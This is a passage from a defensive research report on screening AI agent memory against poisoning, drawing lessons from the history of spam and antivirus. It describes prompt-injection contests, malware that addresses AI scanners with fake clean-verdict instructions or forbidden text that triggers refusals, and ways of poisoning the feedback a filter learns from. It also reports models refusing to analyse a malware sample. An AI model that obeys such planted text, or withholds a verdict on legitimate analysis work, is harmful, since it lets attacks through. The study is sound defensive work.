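The hardest versions combined all the defences.

The organisers told contestants how each defence worked and which steps each attempt had completed, and did not penalise failed attempts. They withheld the system prompt, the exact markers, the name of the tool and the assistant's replies. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

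Fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase succeeded. About half of the emails that reached the model evaded detection, but only 4% of the emails that evaded detection triggered the tool, compared with 19% of those that a detector caught. The wording that made an email effective also made it easier to detect, much as a sales pitch makes spam easier to catch.

A success rate per attempt understates the threat from someone who keeps trying. In the scenario where contestants had to extract a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier eventually did, compared with 32% for the language-model judge and 17% for all the defences together. Across scenarios, successful teams made an average of 89 attempts before first beating the text classifier and 506 before first beating the judge. These averages exclude teams that never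 succeeded, so they understate how hard the defences were to beat.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened every defence and added a blocklist that caught paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is the strongest evidence that layered screening can withstand attackers who get feedback, although the second phase lasted only five weeks and drew about a quarter as many attempts. The organisers changed several defences at once, so they can't say which change helped most.

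They later ran the detectors on every attack that had triggered the tool, whichever defence it had originally faced. The first version of the text classifier caught 60.4% of these attacks from the first phase but only 42.5% from the second. The judge's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, so the share of attacks it missed rose nearly sixfold. TaskTracker caught a larger share of attacks in the second phase than in the first, so the contestants' new methods weren't harder for every kind of detector to catch.

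Some attacks tested on the contest's models also worked on other models. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails unchanged, 47% succeeded against GPT-5 mini and about 23% against GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning.

The contest is an imperfect model of memory poisoning, because every entry had to make the assistant act immediately and so had to convey some kind of request. An attacker who plants a false policy doesn't face the same trade-off between effectiveness and detection.

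### Which attackers can rehearse against a memory screen

Attackers who target an open-source agent can run their own copy with the default settings their victims use, and inspect its memory after each attempt. If the screening model has open weights, as PIGuard and the Llama models behind DataFilter and PromptArmor do, they can run that too. They can usually see its numerical scores as well as its verdicts, so they learn more from each test than Lowd and Meek's spammer could. The developer never finds out about these tests, just as antivirus companies never learned what customers had uploaded to Scan4you.

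Attackers can use commercial assistants the way spammers use test accounts. Anyone can sign up, share a poisoned document with the assistant and check the list of saved memories to see whether the attack worked. If the provider hid that list, users couldn't find and delete poisoned entries. But the provider can look for accounts that submit hundreds of slight variations on one document. Judging by the number of attempts in LLMail-Inject, this would probably expose some attackers, at least those who don't spread their tests across many accounts.

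An attack is harder to test in advance when the target company builds its own screen and never publishes the screen's verdicts. The attacker may learn that an entry was stored only if the agent later acts on it, perhaps after weeks, and a failed attempt may alert the company. The attacker can still practise on a similar product, but the results may not transfer. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant, attacks that had almost always worked did so less often. Lowd and Meek's experiment also found that a word list suited to one filter was a poor choice against the other.

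Varying the filter matters more than keeping its general method secret. LLMail-Inject's contestants didn't know the system prompt or the name of the tool, yet many teams succeeded. The automated attacker that beat SENTINEL had only a list of the signals SENTINEL looked for.

An attacker can also learn a private screen's verdicts from what the agent does. If an agent opens links in a message only after the screen approves it, whoever runs the linked website learns the result, much as remote images gave spammers feedback. An agent also reveals the verdict if it replies to the sender to explain why it refused to save something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often explained in its response that it had found a planted instruction. When it saved nothing, it openly refused in 42% of cases where the attack targeted its conversation and 61% where the attack targeted its actions. These warnings help the user,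 but an agent that handles outside correspondence should leave them out of its replies.

Randomizing some verdicts is a poor substitute for hiding them. Lowd and Meek noted that if a filter gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate, an attacker can repeat each test and average the results. Making errors more frequent near the threshold may even help the attacker locate it, and the deliberate mistakes harm legitimate users.

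Hiding the filter's verdicts from Lowd and Meek's spammer didn't stop the attack, but the spammer had to add roughly 4 times as many words to get past naive Bayes and 17 times as many to get past maximum entropy. Hiding verdicts probably helps even less against weak-signal memory attacks, which can get past a filter that reads only text even if the attacker has never tested them.

An attacker planting a false policy would learn more from a screen that also checks entries against the company's supplier records, staff directory or policy files. A copy of the software shows how the check works but doesn't include those records, so the attacker can practise against a made-up company's files and still not know whether the real ones will contradict the entry.

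## Messages and files that attack the filter itself

An attacker who knows that a language model does the screening can search for wording it will miss, and can also write instructions addressed to the model.

Every filter has to process material that its opponents wrote. If a message included an instruction to deliver it, Graham's Bayesian filter scored those words like any others, but a language model may follow the instruction.

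### Scanners that ran the attacker's code

Antivirus software is the closest precedent. A scanner has to unpack a file and interpret its format before checking it. If the code that does this has a bug, a specially built file can corrupt the scanner's memory and make it run instructions hidden in the file, so that scanning the file is enough to infect the computer.

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, published a series of findings about flaws in Sophos's antivirus software. His *Sophos Antivirus Review* (2011) reported that Sophos had agreed to redesign parts of its product after a first critique. His second paper, *Sophail* (2012), argued that antivirus products by design "introduce a vast attack surface to a hostile environment". CERT/CC's *Sophos Antivirus contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2012) lists the new flaws, several of them in code that read compressed archives, encrypted PDFs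 and Visual Basic programs. An attacker might have used these flaws to take over a computer or crash it. One Sophos feature also effectively disabled a protective mode in Internet Explorer. Sophos issued patches.

Symantec's flaws were worse. Ormandy (2016), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, showed that an attacker could exploit them just by emailing someone a file. The recipient didn't have to open it, because Symantec's software inspected everything that arrived. On Windows, some of the code that unpacked files ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a successful attack gives control of the whole machine. Symantec had also included other people's code in its software without updating it for at least seven years. All its products used the same engine, so the flaws affected 17 business products and eight Norton products, according to *Google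 Found Disastrous Symantec and Norton Vulnerabilities* (Hackett, 2016).

One of the Symantec bugs was in code that ran only at the most aggressive scanning level. The default setting automatically scanned some files at that level, so a file that attracted extra scrutiny also reached the vulnerable code. A memory screen that passes doubtful entries to a more capable model with more access would carry a similar risk.

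Malware scanners ran with high privileges because they needed to inspect the whole system. Stevens (2018) explains in *Windows Defender's Sandbox* that this was dangerous because code that reads many file formats is long, long code has many bugs, and a bug in a highly privileged program does the most damage. Microsoft acknowledged that researchers inside and outside the company had found such flaws in Windows Defender, though it had not seen attackers target them.

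In October 2018 Microsoft introduced a sandbox, a restricted process that can do little harm if an attacker takes it over. Microsoft moved the riskiest work, such as reading untrusted files, into the sandbox and left the rest in a privileged process. The sandbox can request data but can't start scans. The privileged process still repaired infected files, because a hijacked sandbox could otherwise have altered those files.

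The change took years and met objections about speed, since almost every file operation passes through the scanner. The Hacker News (2018) noted that the sandbox was off by default at launch. Microsoft's current documentation still explains how to turn it on, and says that Defender otherwise scans files in the privileged process.

A sandbox protects the computer, but code that takes over the sandboxed process can still report that a file is clean. The verdict matters more for a memory screen, because an agent with access to email or payments may later act on whatever the screen lets through. Symantec could correct a faulty line of code, but the remedy for a memory screen is less certain because no single line makes a language model follow text it was supposed to inspect.

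### Text addressed to AI scanners

Security companies began finding such text in real malware in 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program that someone uploaded that June to VirusTotal, a public scanning service. The program contained an instruction to report the file as harmless. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 ignored the instruction and continued their analysis. The program looked half-finished, so its author may only have been experimenting.

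In December 2025 the software security company Koi found a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, that stole passwords and keys from developers' computers. The package included a note telling any AI reader that the code was legitimate. Koi does not know whether the note fooled any scanner. Developers had downloaded the package about 17,000 times, but this isn't evidence that the note worked, because another organisation had flagged an earlier version in February 2024 and npm had never removed it.

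That same month Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 calls this a bypass of AI ad review in its heading, but says in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker.

Phishing mail has followed the same course. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) reported possible hidden instructions in messages to Gmail users. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a campaign whose messages contained hidden text disguised as browser data. Scholten and Filar work for Sublime Security, whose detector flagged the messages. Their colleagues Bertiger and Wescott say explicit commands make up less than 1% of the prompt injection that Sublime sees.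 Most of the rest is innocent filler meant to change a message's score, which is the old padding trick. Wescott told IT Brew of the filler, "We did not see it work".

These figures come from one vendor's observations of its own customers' mail. They can't show how often such text succeeds, because a message that fooled Sublime's detector might not have been counted.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt in Mac malware that the company links to North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI analyst stop its analysis by convincing it that its session is failing. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether they work. Apple's built-in scanner identifies the file by its hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents, so messages written for a model cannot affect the result.

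### When the model refuses to answer

Attackers had more success with text that stops the scanner from giving a verdict at all. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined a sample of Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through software packages. It opened with material that AI providers' safety filters are designed to block. Cohen, a researcher at JFrog, gave the file to several models in the ways people ordinarily use them:

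| Model | How Cohen used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every mode tested | Blocked, no verdict |
| Gemini | Through the programming interface | Blocked, no verdict |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Detected the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Qwen | As tested | Detected the malware |

In some blocked cases, the model had begun to list what was wrong with the file when the safety filter deleted its answer. A more capable model would not have helped. The malware then gets through if the program that called the model treats a missing answer as a pass. Cohen tested one file, and providers adjust their filters often, so the pattern across models may already have changed.

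Several companies examined this campaign. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), relying on two other firms, Socket and StepSecurity, describes a wave in June that compromised 37 files across 19 Python packages and included instructions to return a clean verdict. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis that found both fake instructions and material likely to trigger a refusal. These reports firmly establish that the text exists, but none identifies a deployed scanner that passed a package because of it, so its effect is not well established.

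The web survey by Khodayari and colleagues, who don't sell a scanner, comes closest to independent confirmation. It confirms that people write instructions to AI systems in bulk. But most of the instructions it describes target crawlers, search tools, customer-support agents and hiring software, so it doesn't show that people often target security scanners.

### How much the text changes verdicts

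Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) is the largest test. In March 2026 the company, which hosts other people's code, found scripts containing thousands of lines written to assure AI auditors that the code was safe. Its researchers then added similar notes to 100 scripts they knew were malicious or abusive, and sent the scripts to seven models in 18,400 calls.

Small numbers of notes reduced detection the most. Twenty or fewer lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. At 1,000 notes, some models treated the repetition itself as suspicious, and another cheaper model flagged 91% of the scripts. Small numbers of notes hardly affected one of the stronger models, and its detection rate rose from 67% to 76% at 1,000.

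Cloudflare also reports that average detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when the notes made up less than 1% of a file, and reached 99% when they made up more than a quarter. File size probably explains much of this. The same number of notes makes up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models did badly on large files anyway. They caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes. The drop from 90% to 67% is better evidence that the notes themselves reduced detection.

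At 1,000 notes, two of the stronger models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it compared detection rates by share of notes. A company whose software lets a script through when it can't read the answer would therefore have lower detection rates than those in the comparison.

Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before the model reads the code, which loses little because comments have no effect when a program runs. The same method doesn't work for agent memory, because the agent may later read every word of an entry. A memory screen can drop text that was invisible on the original page, but it can't discard other text on the grounds that it will have no effect.

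### Isolating the screening model

Giving the screening model no tools is the direct equivalent of the antivirus sandbox. Check Point Research noted that some analysts had connected models to live malware investigations with authority to run commands on a computer, which repeats the old mistake of reading hostile files with high privileges. A memory screen doesn't need that authority, because it can return a verdict and leave a conventional program to store the entry. An attacker who takes control of the screen then gains only one wrong verdict, although that may be all the attacker wants.

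If the screen has no memory of its own, one hostile entry can't influence its verdicts on later ones, but the screen also has less evidence to use. AM-Sentry's strictest policy checks whether a new entry contradicts existing memories, so poisoned entries already in the store can reach the screen. A developer could instead let the screen consult records that outsiders can't write to, such as a staff directory.

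A narrow output format, such as a choice between allow, block and hold, keeps the screen from passing an attacker's text on to another model. The format doesn't make the choice correct, since "allow" is a valid answer. The screen also needs a rule for answers that don't fit the format. Cohen and Zscaler both advise treating a refusal as a reason to look further, never as a pass, which for memory means holding the entry.

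Holding entries for review also has drawbacks. Legitimate notes from a hospital or a security team may trigger the same safety filters. An attacker could also put text that triggers them into a shared document. The screen would then hold everything the agent tried to save from that document, and the reviewers' queue would grow. Before using a model as a screen, developers should measure how often it refuses ordinary entries from their own field.

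Both companies also recommend marking the inspected text as data. Some evidence suggests that structure helps. When Khodayari and colleagues gave models plain text extracted from web pages, smaller models obeyed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was 0.2–1.1%. But the models were summarising pages rather than judging them, and nobody had tuned the instructions to those models. Markers also offer less protection if an attacker can predict them, and the Mac malware's fake messages imitate the markers that an analysis program might use to separate data from instructions. Marking also doesn't prevent refusals, because a safety filter assesses the whole input, including the text marked as data.

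A second detector is most useful if it can't fail in the same way as the first. Google uses separate classifiers to remove malicious instructions from emails and files before its Gemini assistant answers questions about them. A small classifier such as PIGuard only produces a score, so text can mislead it but can't make it follow instructions. If a screen flagged every entry that either PIGuard or PromptArmor flagged in MPBench, and the two missed attacks independently, it would detect about 92% of strong-signal attacks, up from PromptArmor's 84%, and about 53% of weak-signal attacks, up from 42.5%. False positives would rise from 1% to at most 1.33%. The gains would be smaller if the two miss the same attacks, which is likely for entries that look ordinary.

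Malware scanners have better second detectors than memory filters do. The Shai-Hulud sample ran code as soon as someone installed it, although the package supposedly contained only type definitions. A simple rule can catch that behavior even if a model misclassifies the package. When an agent stores a planted refund policy, there is no similar behavior for a rule to detect.

Text addressed to the screen can be evidence of an attack, because ordinary customers and colleagues rarely have a reason to write to one. Someone planting a plausible false policy has little reason to include such text, since it would add a recognisable command to an entry that might have passed without one. It is more useful to an attacker whose entry already contains a command and is likely to be caught anyway. Isolation therefore mainly helps a screen keep detecting strong-signal attacks, and does little to improve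 its detection of weak-signal ones.

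## Corrupting the feedback a filter learns from

Isolation limits what an attacker can do to a screen while it reads an entry. A filter that learns faces another risk when its developer retrains it on past verdicts and corrections, because some of that material comes from attackers. Corrupting the labels, votes or examples a filter learns from is called feedback poisoning.

### From verdict to label and back

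A spam filter classifies each message, and the recipient may correct the classification. The provider labels the message based on the classification and any correction, then trains the next version of the filter on the labelled message.

Attackers can enter this loop at several points. Anyone can supply examples by sending messages, and anyone with accounts at the provider can also supply corrections. If the provider takes its labels from another filter, an attacker who can predict that filter's verdicts controls the labels too.

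*The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) described Gmail's feedback loop. Google counted how much spam and legitimate mail came from each internet address and domain, using automatic verdicts and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". It used these counts to give each sender a reputation, and sent mail from the worst senders straight to the spam folder. The clicks also helped train Google's filtering rules.

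Most people rarely mark messages as spam or not spam, and those who do are correcting the filter's mistakes. The provider therefore has to guess the labels of all other messages, and the obvious guess is that the filter classified them correctly. Taylor and colleagues warned that if fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training set as legitimate mail, which would help the attacker without the attacker submitting any feedback.

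*Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) separates attacks on a filter's integrity, which let malicious items through, from attacks on its availability, which make it block legitimate ones. A spammer can benefit from both. If a filter keeps hiding real mail, people have to search the spam folder or switch the filter off, and either way they see the spam. Other attackers may want to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

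### Poisoning 1% of the training set

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested availability attacks on SpamBayes, the open-source filter that Wittel and Wu had earlier tried to evade. The emails came from the TREC 2005 corpus, a research collection of 92,189 messages built around mail from the energy company Enron. In the main test, SpamBayes trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam.

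The attacker in this test could write the body of a message but had little control over its headers. SpamBayes also learned every attack message as spam, which it was. The attack works because of how SpamBayes scores a word:

score = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 0 is evidence of legitimate mail, and one near 1 is evidence of spam. SpamBayes slightly adjusts the scores of rare words, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores in a message.

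Suppose a client's name appears in 10 of the 5,000 legitimate messages (0.2%) and in no spam, so its score is 0. The attacker sends 101 messages containing that name among tens of thousands of other words. The name now appears in 101 of 5,101 spam messages (2%), and its score rises to about 0.9. The score of a word found in half of all legitimate mail would hardly change. The attack most distorts the scores of the rarer, more personal words that Graham had counted on to protect each recipient.

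Nelson and colleagues filled their attack messages with either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a set of online discussion groups. The Usenet list did more harm because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 such messages, about 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that at that point most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

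The 1% figure understates how much text the attacker had to supply. Nelson and colleagues note that 204 attack messages contained 6.4 to 7 times as many tokens (words and similar units) as the original training set. With 101 messages, the attacker would still have supplied about three-quarters of all the text. A limit on message length would stop this version of the attack. Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to such a limit, but did not test this.

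Their targeted attack needs far less text, because the attacker includes only words likely to appear in the message to be blocked. A dishonest contractor, for example, could send spam that mentions competitors' names, products and staff. The researchers tried this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, adding 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000 (6% of the set, though they report 16%). When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter's verdict changed for 60% of targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the attack succeeded 32% of the time.

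Partial knowledge is enough because the scores of the words the attacker guesses rise a lot, while the scores of the missed words fall only slightly.

### Rejecting examples that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Before learning from a message, the system trains one small filter with it and another without it, then compares their errors on a separate set of mail. Each filter learns from 20 messages and classifies 50. The system repeats the comparison five times with different samples and discards the message if it adds too many errors on average.

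This defense caught every dictionary attack message the researchers tried and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The gap is fairly narrow, and even ordinary spam did noticeable damage, probably because a single message has a lot of influence on a filter trained on only 20. The researchers called the experiment preliminary.

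The defence could not tell targeted attack messages from ordinary spam. A targeted attack is aimed at a message that has not arrived yet, so the damage may not show up in the comparison set. Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after an attack. That kept legitimate mail out of the spam category, but SpamBayes then marked almost all spam as "unsure".

Kaspersky later found the same weakness in a commercial product. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes an experiment on DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds suspicious emails while the company updates its other spam rules. The network examines technical headers and learns from the verdicts of Kaspersky's main spam engine. The researchers imagined an attacker who sends obvious spam with headers that imitate a rival company's. The main engine correctly labels it as spam, and the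 network learns to associate the rival's headers with spam.

Once fake headers made up more than 5% of the training data, the network strongly tended to quarantine the rival's real mail. In a training set of 100 million messages, that would take more than 5 million fakes, which Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect. A variant of the attack tied to the new model's release date needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 messages.

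The network's precision and detection rate on test data barely changed in either case, so a developer who checked only those figures would have released the poisoned model. Kaspersky detected most of the attacks by comparing how the old and new models scored legitimate mail. The comparison missed an attack designed to take effect a year later, because the new model behaved normally until then.

### Spammers who voted

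Attackers have poisoned feedback on real services too. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers used networks of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes made their messages look legitimate to the filter, so their servers could send for longer. The researchers' detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

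Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that Google still regularly saw some of the most advanced spam groups report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Gmail faced at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report how much extra spam, if any, reached inboxes. The attackers' persistence suggests they expected the false reports to help, though spammers have kept using other tricks long after filters learned to catch them.

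Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of accounts or addresses can supply. A developer should also run the new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic, and release it only if it correctly classifies a curated set of attacks and normal content. This test can reveal broad damage but, like Nelson and colleagues' defence, it can miss an attack on one company's mail.

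He also warns against letting complaints trigger penalties automatically, because people will use complaints to attack legitimate targets. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to try to lower its ranking.

### Weighting reports by track record

If every report counts equally, whoever controls the most accounts has the most influence. Some anti-spam systems therefore gave more weight to people whose past reports had proved reliable. Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* describes a commercial system that filtered mail for about 180 million people. New reporters start with no trust. They gain a little when trusted reporters agree with them and lose more when trusted reporters disagree. When trusted reporters are divided over a message, such as a newsletter, the system marks it as contested and leaves the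 decision to other checks.

Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, published the workings of a similar system. Each user has a trust level t between 0 and 1. When trusted users' reports identify a message as spam, the system rewards one or more of the people who reported it first. Anyone who votes "not spam" on such a message loses trust:

- after a reward, trust becomes t + α(1 − t)
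- after a false "not spam" vote, trust becomes t − βt

The system can reward a user at most once a day but can penalise every false vote. If α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and a user's reports count only once trust reaches 0.9, a new account needs 22 days of rewards to qualify. One false "not spam" vote cuts its trust from 0.9 to 0.09, and the account needs another 21 days of rewards to recover. A spammer would therefore have to help the provider catch other people's spam for about three weeks before each false vote that counts.

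Zheleva and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users supplied half of each day's reports, and 70% of their reports were false. The table shows who ended up in the trusted group.

| α (trust gained) | β (trust lost) | Malicious share of trusted group | Share of honest users trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |
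| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |

Even at the strictest setting, malicious users were more likely to gain trust if they reported honestly most of the time. But they made up less than 20% of the trusted group as long as they were a small share of all accounts.

The system was also tested on 30 days of real reports from a large email provider, where 34,803 trusted users reported 43.8% of the spam campaigns that had got past the provider's existing filter. But a campaign counted as caught after a single trusted report, and coverage fell sharply when the system required more. The test also used an α of 0.3 and a trust threshold of 0.3, so users could become trusted after one or two days of rewards. The good coverage therefore came from different settings than the good resistance to attackers.

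Track records are also a weaker defence against hijacked accounts, because a hijacker takes over the trust the owner has earned. Cloudmark argues that one or a few trusted identities can do only negligible damage, but the campaign that Ramachandran and colleagues studied may have involved more than a million accounts.

### Clean files made to look malicious

Antivirus companies had a similar problem with the labels they took from each other. There were too many new files for any one company to analyse, so they shared samples and verdicts, partly through VirusTotal. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab publicised an experiment in which it uploaded harmless files and labelled some of them as malicious. Within a week and a half, according to Reuters, as many as 14 other companies were flagging all ten files. (Kaspersky Lab says it uploaded 20.)

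Boris Sharov, chief executive of the rival company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later about half of all the products did.

On 6 March 2013, someone used this weakness to cause harm by feeding Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products search for. The systems learned to detect the doctored files, and the genuine ones were similar enough to match. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malicious. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers and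 that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

Other companies had the same problem. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that waves of such samples arrived about four times a year for roughly four years, until early 2013. Avast found doctored versions of many network drivers.

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the company of secretly tricking rivals into flagging clean files. They said the attacks took place over more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They also said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of them, partly to punish companies he believed were copying Kaspersky Lab's work. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the 2013 attack on Microsoft.

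Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied the accusations, calling them "meritless and simply false". It said its 2010 experiment was a one-off, that it had made the results public and that it had itself been a victim in 2012. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Eugene Kaspersky said the culprit remained unknown. Two weeks later, in a second statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) rejected further claims based on leaked emails, which it said might not be genuine. Sharov also doubted the allegation.

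Microsoft described its own failure, which is evidence that the attacks worked even though who carried them out is disputed. Security executives told Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem by 2015, partly because companies were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and were spending more on checking for errors. Sharov described one such check, in which a company tests new detections against a large collection of files it knows to be clean.

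### Where a memory screen learns

Many screens for agent memory don't learn in use. PromptArmor's past verdicts, for instance, don't affect later ones. A screen could learn in at least four ways, and the evidence differs for each.

**User approvals.** A screen that holds an entry for review can treat the user's decision as a label. The closest precedent is the "not spam" button. Providers can score how reliable each user's reports are, but only when many people judge the same message. A note about one company's refund policy may have a single reviewer, whose judgement the provider can't compare with anyone else's. Mass campaigns such as the "Summarize with AI" prompts are an exception, because many users may review similar entries.

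The attacker may not need to hijack an account either, because an honest user may approve a plausible false policy. In MPBench, most of the commands triggered by a user's ordinary reply got into memory on both agents, which shows how easily an agent can mistake a reply for consent. But these results measure single writes, not how mistaken approvals affect a screen that later trains on them. The forecast that approvals will mislead a screen therefore rests on the analogy with spam votes.

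A provider that pools approvals from all its customers gets more data, but also lets attackers corrupt it by opening accounts, planting entries and approving them. If the provider keeps each customer's feedback separate, an attacker's approvals can't affect other customers, but each customer has so few labels that a handful of bad ones could matter. Five bad labels would be 1% of a set of 500 reviewed entries.

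A-MemGuard stores the reasoning it rejects as "lessons" for checking later plans. If forged entries outnumber genuine ones, as in the FARMA attack, the system would by design reject the genuine reasoning and store it as a lesson about what to avoid. That false lesson could keep interfering with correct plans after someone deletes the forgeries, much as an attack message in Nelson and colleagues' study keeps affecting SpamBayes until someone removes it from the training set. The FARMA tests support the first part of this forecast, but the lasting effect is an inference from the design.

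Developers can save money by having a large model label memory writes and training a small classifier on the results. Kaspersky's experiment is the nearest precedent, because DeepQuarantine also learned from another system's verdicts. An attacker might send obviously malicious text that mentions a particular supplier. The large model would correctly label it as poison, but the small classifier might learn to block legitimate entries about that supplier. How much text this would take is unknown, because DeepQuarantine learned from email headers rather than prose.

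The labels can also be wrong without sabotage. PromptArmor missed most weak-signal attacks in MPBench, so a classifier trained on its verdicts would receive most of those attacks labelled as legitimate. Gmail's filter could similarly have learned that a new kind of spam was legitimate if most recipients had failed to report it.

This loop is easier to corrupt when attacks are rare. In Nelson and colleagues' main test, 101 attack messages were added to 5,000 other spam messages, making up 2% of the spam. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a screen like PromptArmor would catch only about 68 poisoned entries in a million memory writes. If an attacker added 101 entries containing obvious commands, the screen would catch about 85 of them. Even if reviewers removed every false alarm, that attacker would have written more than half of the poisoned examples the classifier learned from.

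HERMES revises its stored procedures as it uses them, and it counts each run without an error in favour of the steps involved, including harmful ones. Dash and colleagues argue that over time the agent can refine a poisoned procedure into a more effective attack.

MPBench provides direct evidence only for the start of this process, in which harmful steps enter HERMES's procedures and influence a later session. The argument about repeated refinement comes from an analysis of how the agent works. A screen that checked procedures less strictly after a long record of successful runs would make the problem worse, because the harmful steps in use longest would get the least scrutiny. An error-free run shows only that the software accepted the step. The developer would have to check what the step did, such as which server it contacted, to learn whether it was safe.

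People may also react differently when a poisoned memory screen blocks legitimate entries. Refused writes are hard to notice, so users may not think to switch the screen off, and an attack that suppresses one supplier's details could last for months. If the screen instead holds entries for approval, an attacker who makes it hold too many could drive users to approve everything without reading it. Those approvals would then become training labels for the screen's next version.

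The precautions used in email filtering still apply. A developer can limit how many training examples come from one source, keep a reference set of entries that outsiders can't influence, and compare each new version's verdicts on legitimate writes with the old version's. To catch a targeted attack, the reference set has to include the entries an attacker would most want to block or imitate, such as suppliers' bank details and approval rules. The developer should test those few entries separately, because changed verdicts on them might barely affect the overall accuracy score.

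## How fast detection decays and what retraining restores

A developer who never retrains a screen gives attackers no labels to corrupt, but the screen becomes less accurate as the text it reads changes. This change, called drift, can affect the attacks, the legitimate text or the base rate.

### What changes in the traffic

Fawcett's *In vivo spam filtering* describes how both the content of spam and its share of email drift. In one month of one person's mail, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. That share changes with the volume of legitimate mail, even when the amount of spam stays the same. In a spam archive from 2002, words such as "free" and "click" came and went all year, "christmas" surged near the end, and "nigeria" and "lagos" surged in the week when a money-transfer scam spread. A filter that learned only from recent mail would repeatedly lose patterns that later return.

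Some drift occurs because spammers adapt to the filter. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers gradually began sending through reputable free email services because providers had started to authenticate senders. Focused campaigns changed much faster. When phishers targeted one bank's customers, the source and content of their messages could "evolve hourly", and the filter had to adapt from few examples.

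Legitimate memory writes will also change, for example when a company adopts new software or replaces a supplier. Precision also depends on the share of writes that are poisoned, so it can change even if the screen performs the same. If an attack campaign raised that share from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, PromptArmor's precision would rise from 0.7% to 6.3%, then fall again when the campaign ended.

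Developers can cause drift themselves. Some classifiers work on embeddings, the numerical representations of text that another model produces. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) warns that a small update to that model can silently break the classifier, and recommends retraining the classifier after every update.

### Why shuffled tests hide decay

Researchers often test a filter by shuffling a collection of examples, training on one part and testing on the rest. The filter then learns from some examples newer than those it is tested on. Malware comes in families of related programs, so a shuffled training set probably includes a relative of almost everything in the test set. But a deployed scanner has to detect families that didn't exist when it was trained.

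*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot of data can't reveal drift, however a researcher splits it. MPBench is a snapshot, so we can't tell from its detection rates how long they would last.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that shuffling was one reason Android malware detection looked like a solved problem. Published F1 scores had reached 0.99. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in an extended *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. Using the apps from 2014, they trained Drebin, a simple linear model, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. They then tested both month by month on the next four years.

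To compare classifiers over time, they calculated the area under the monthly F1 curve, which they call AUT:
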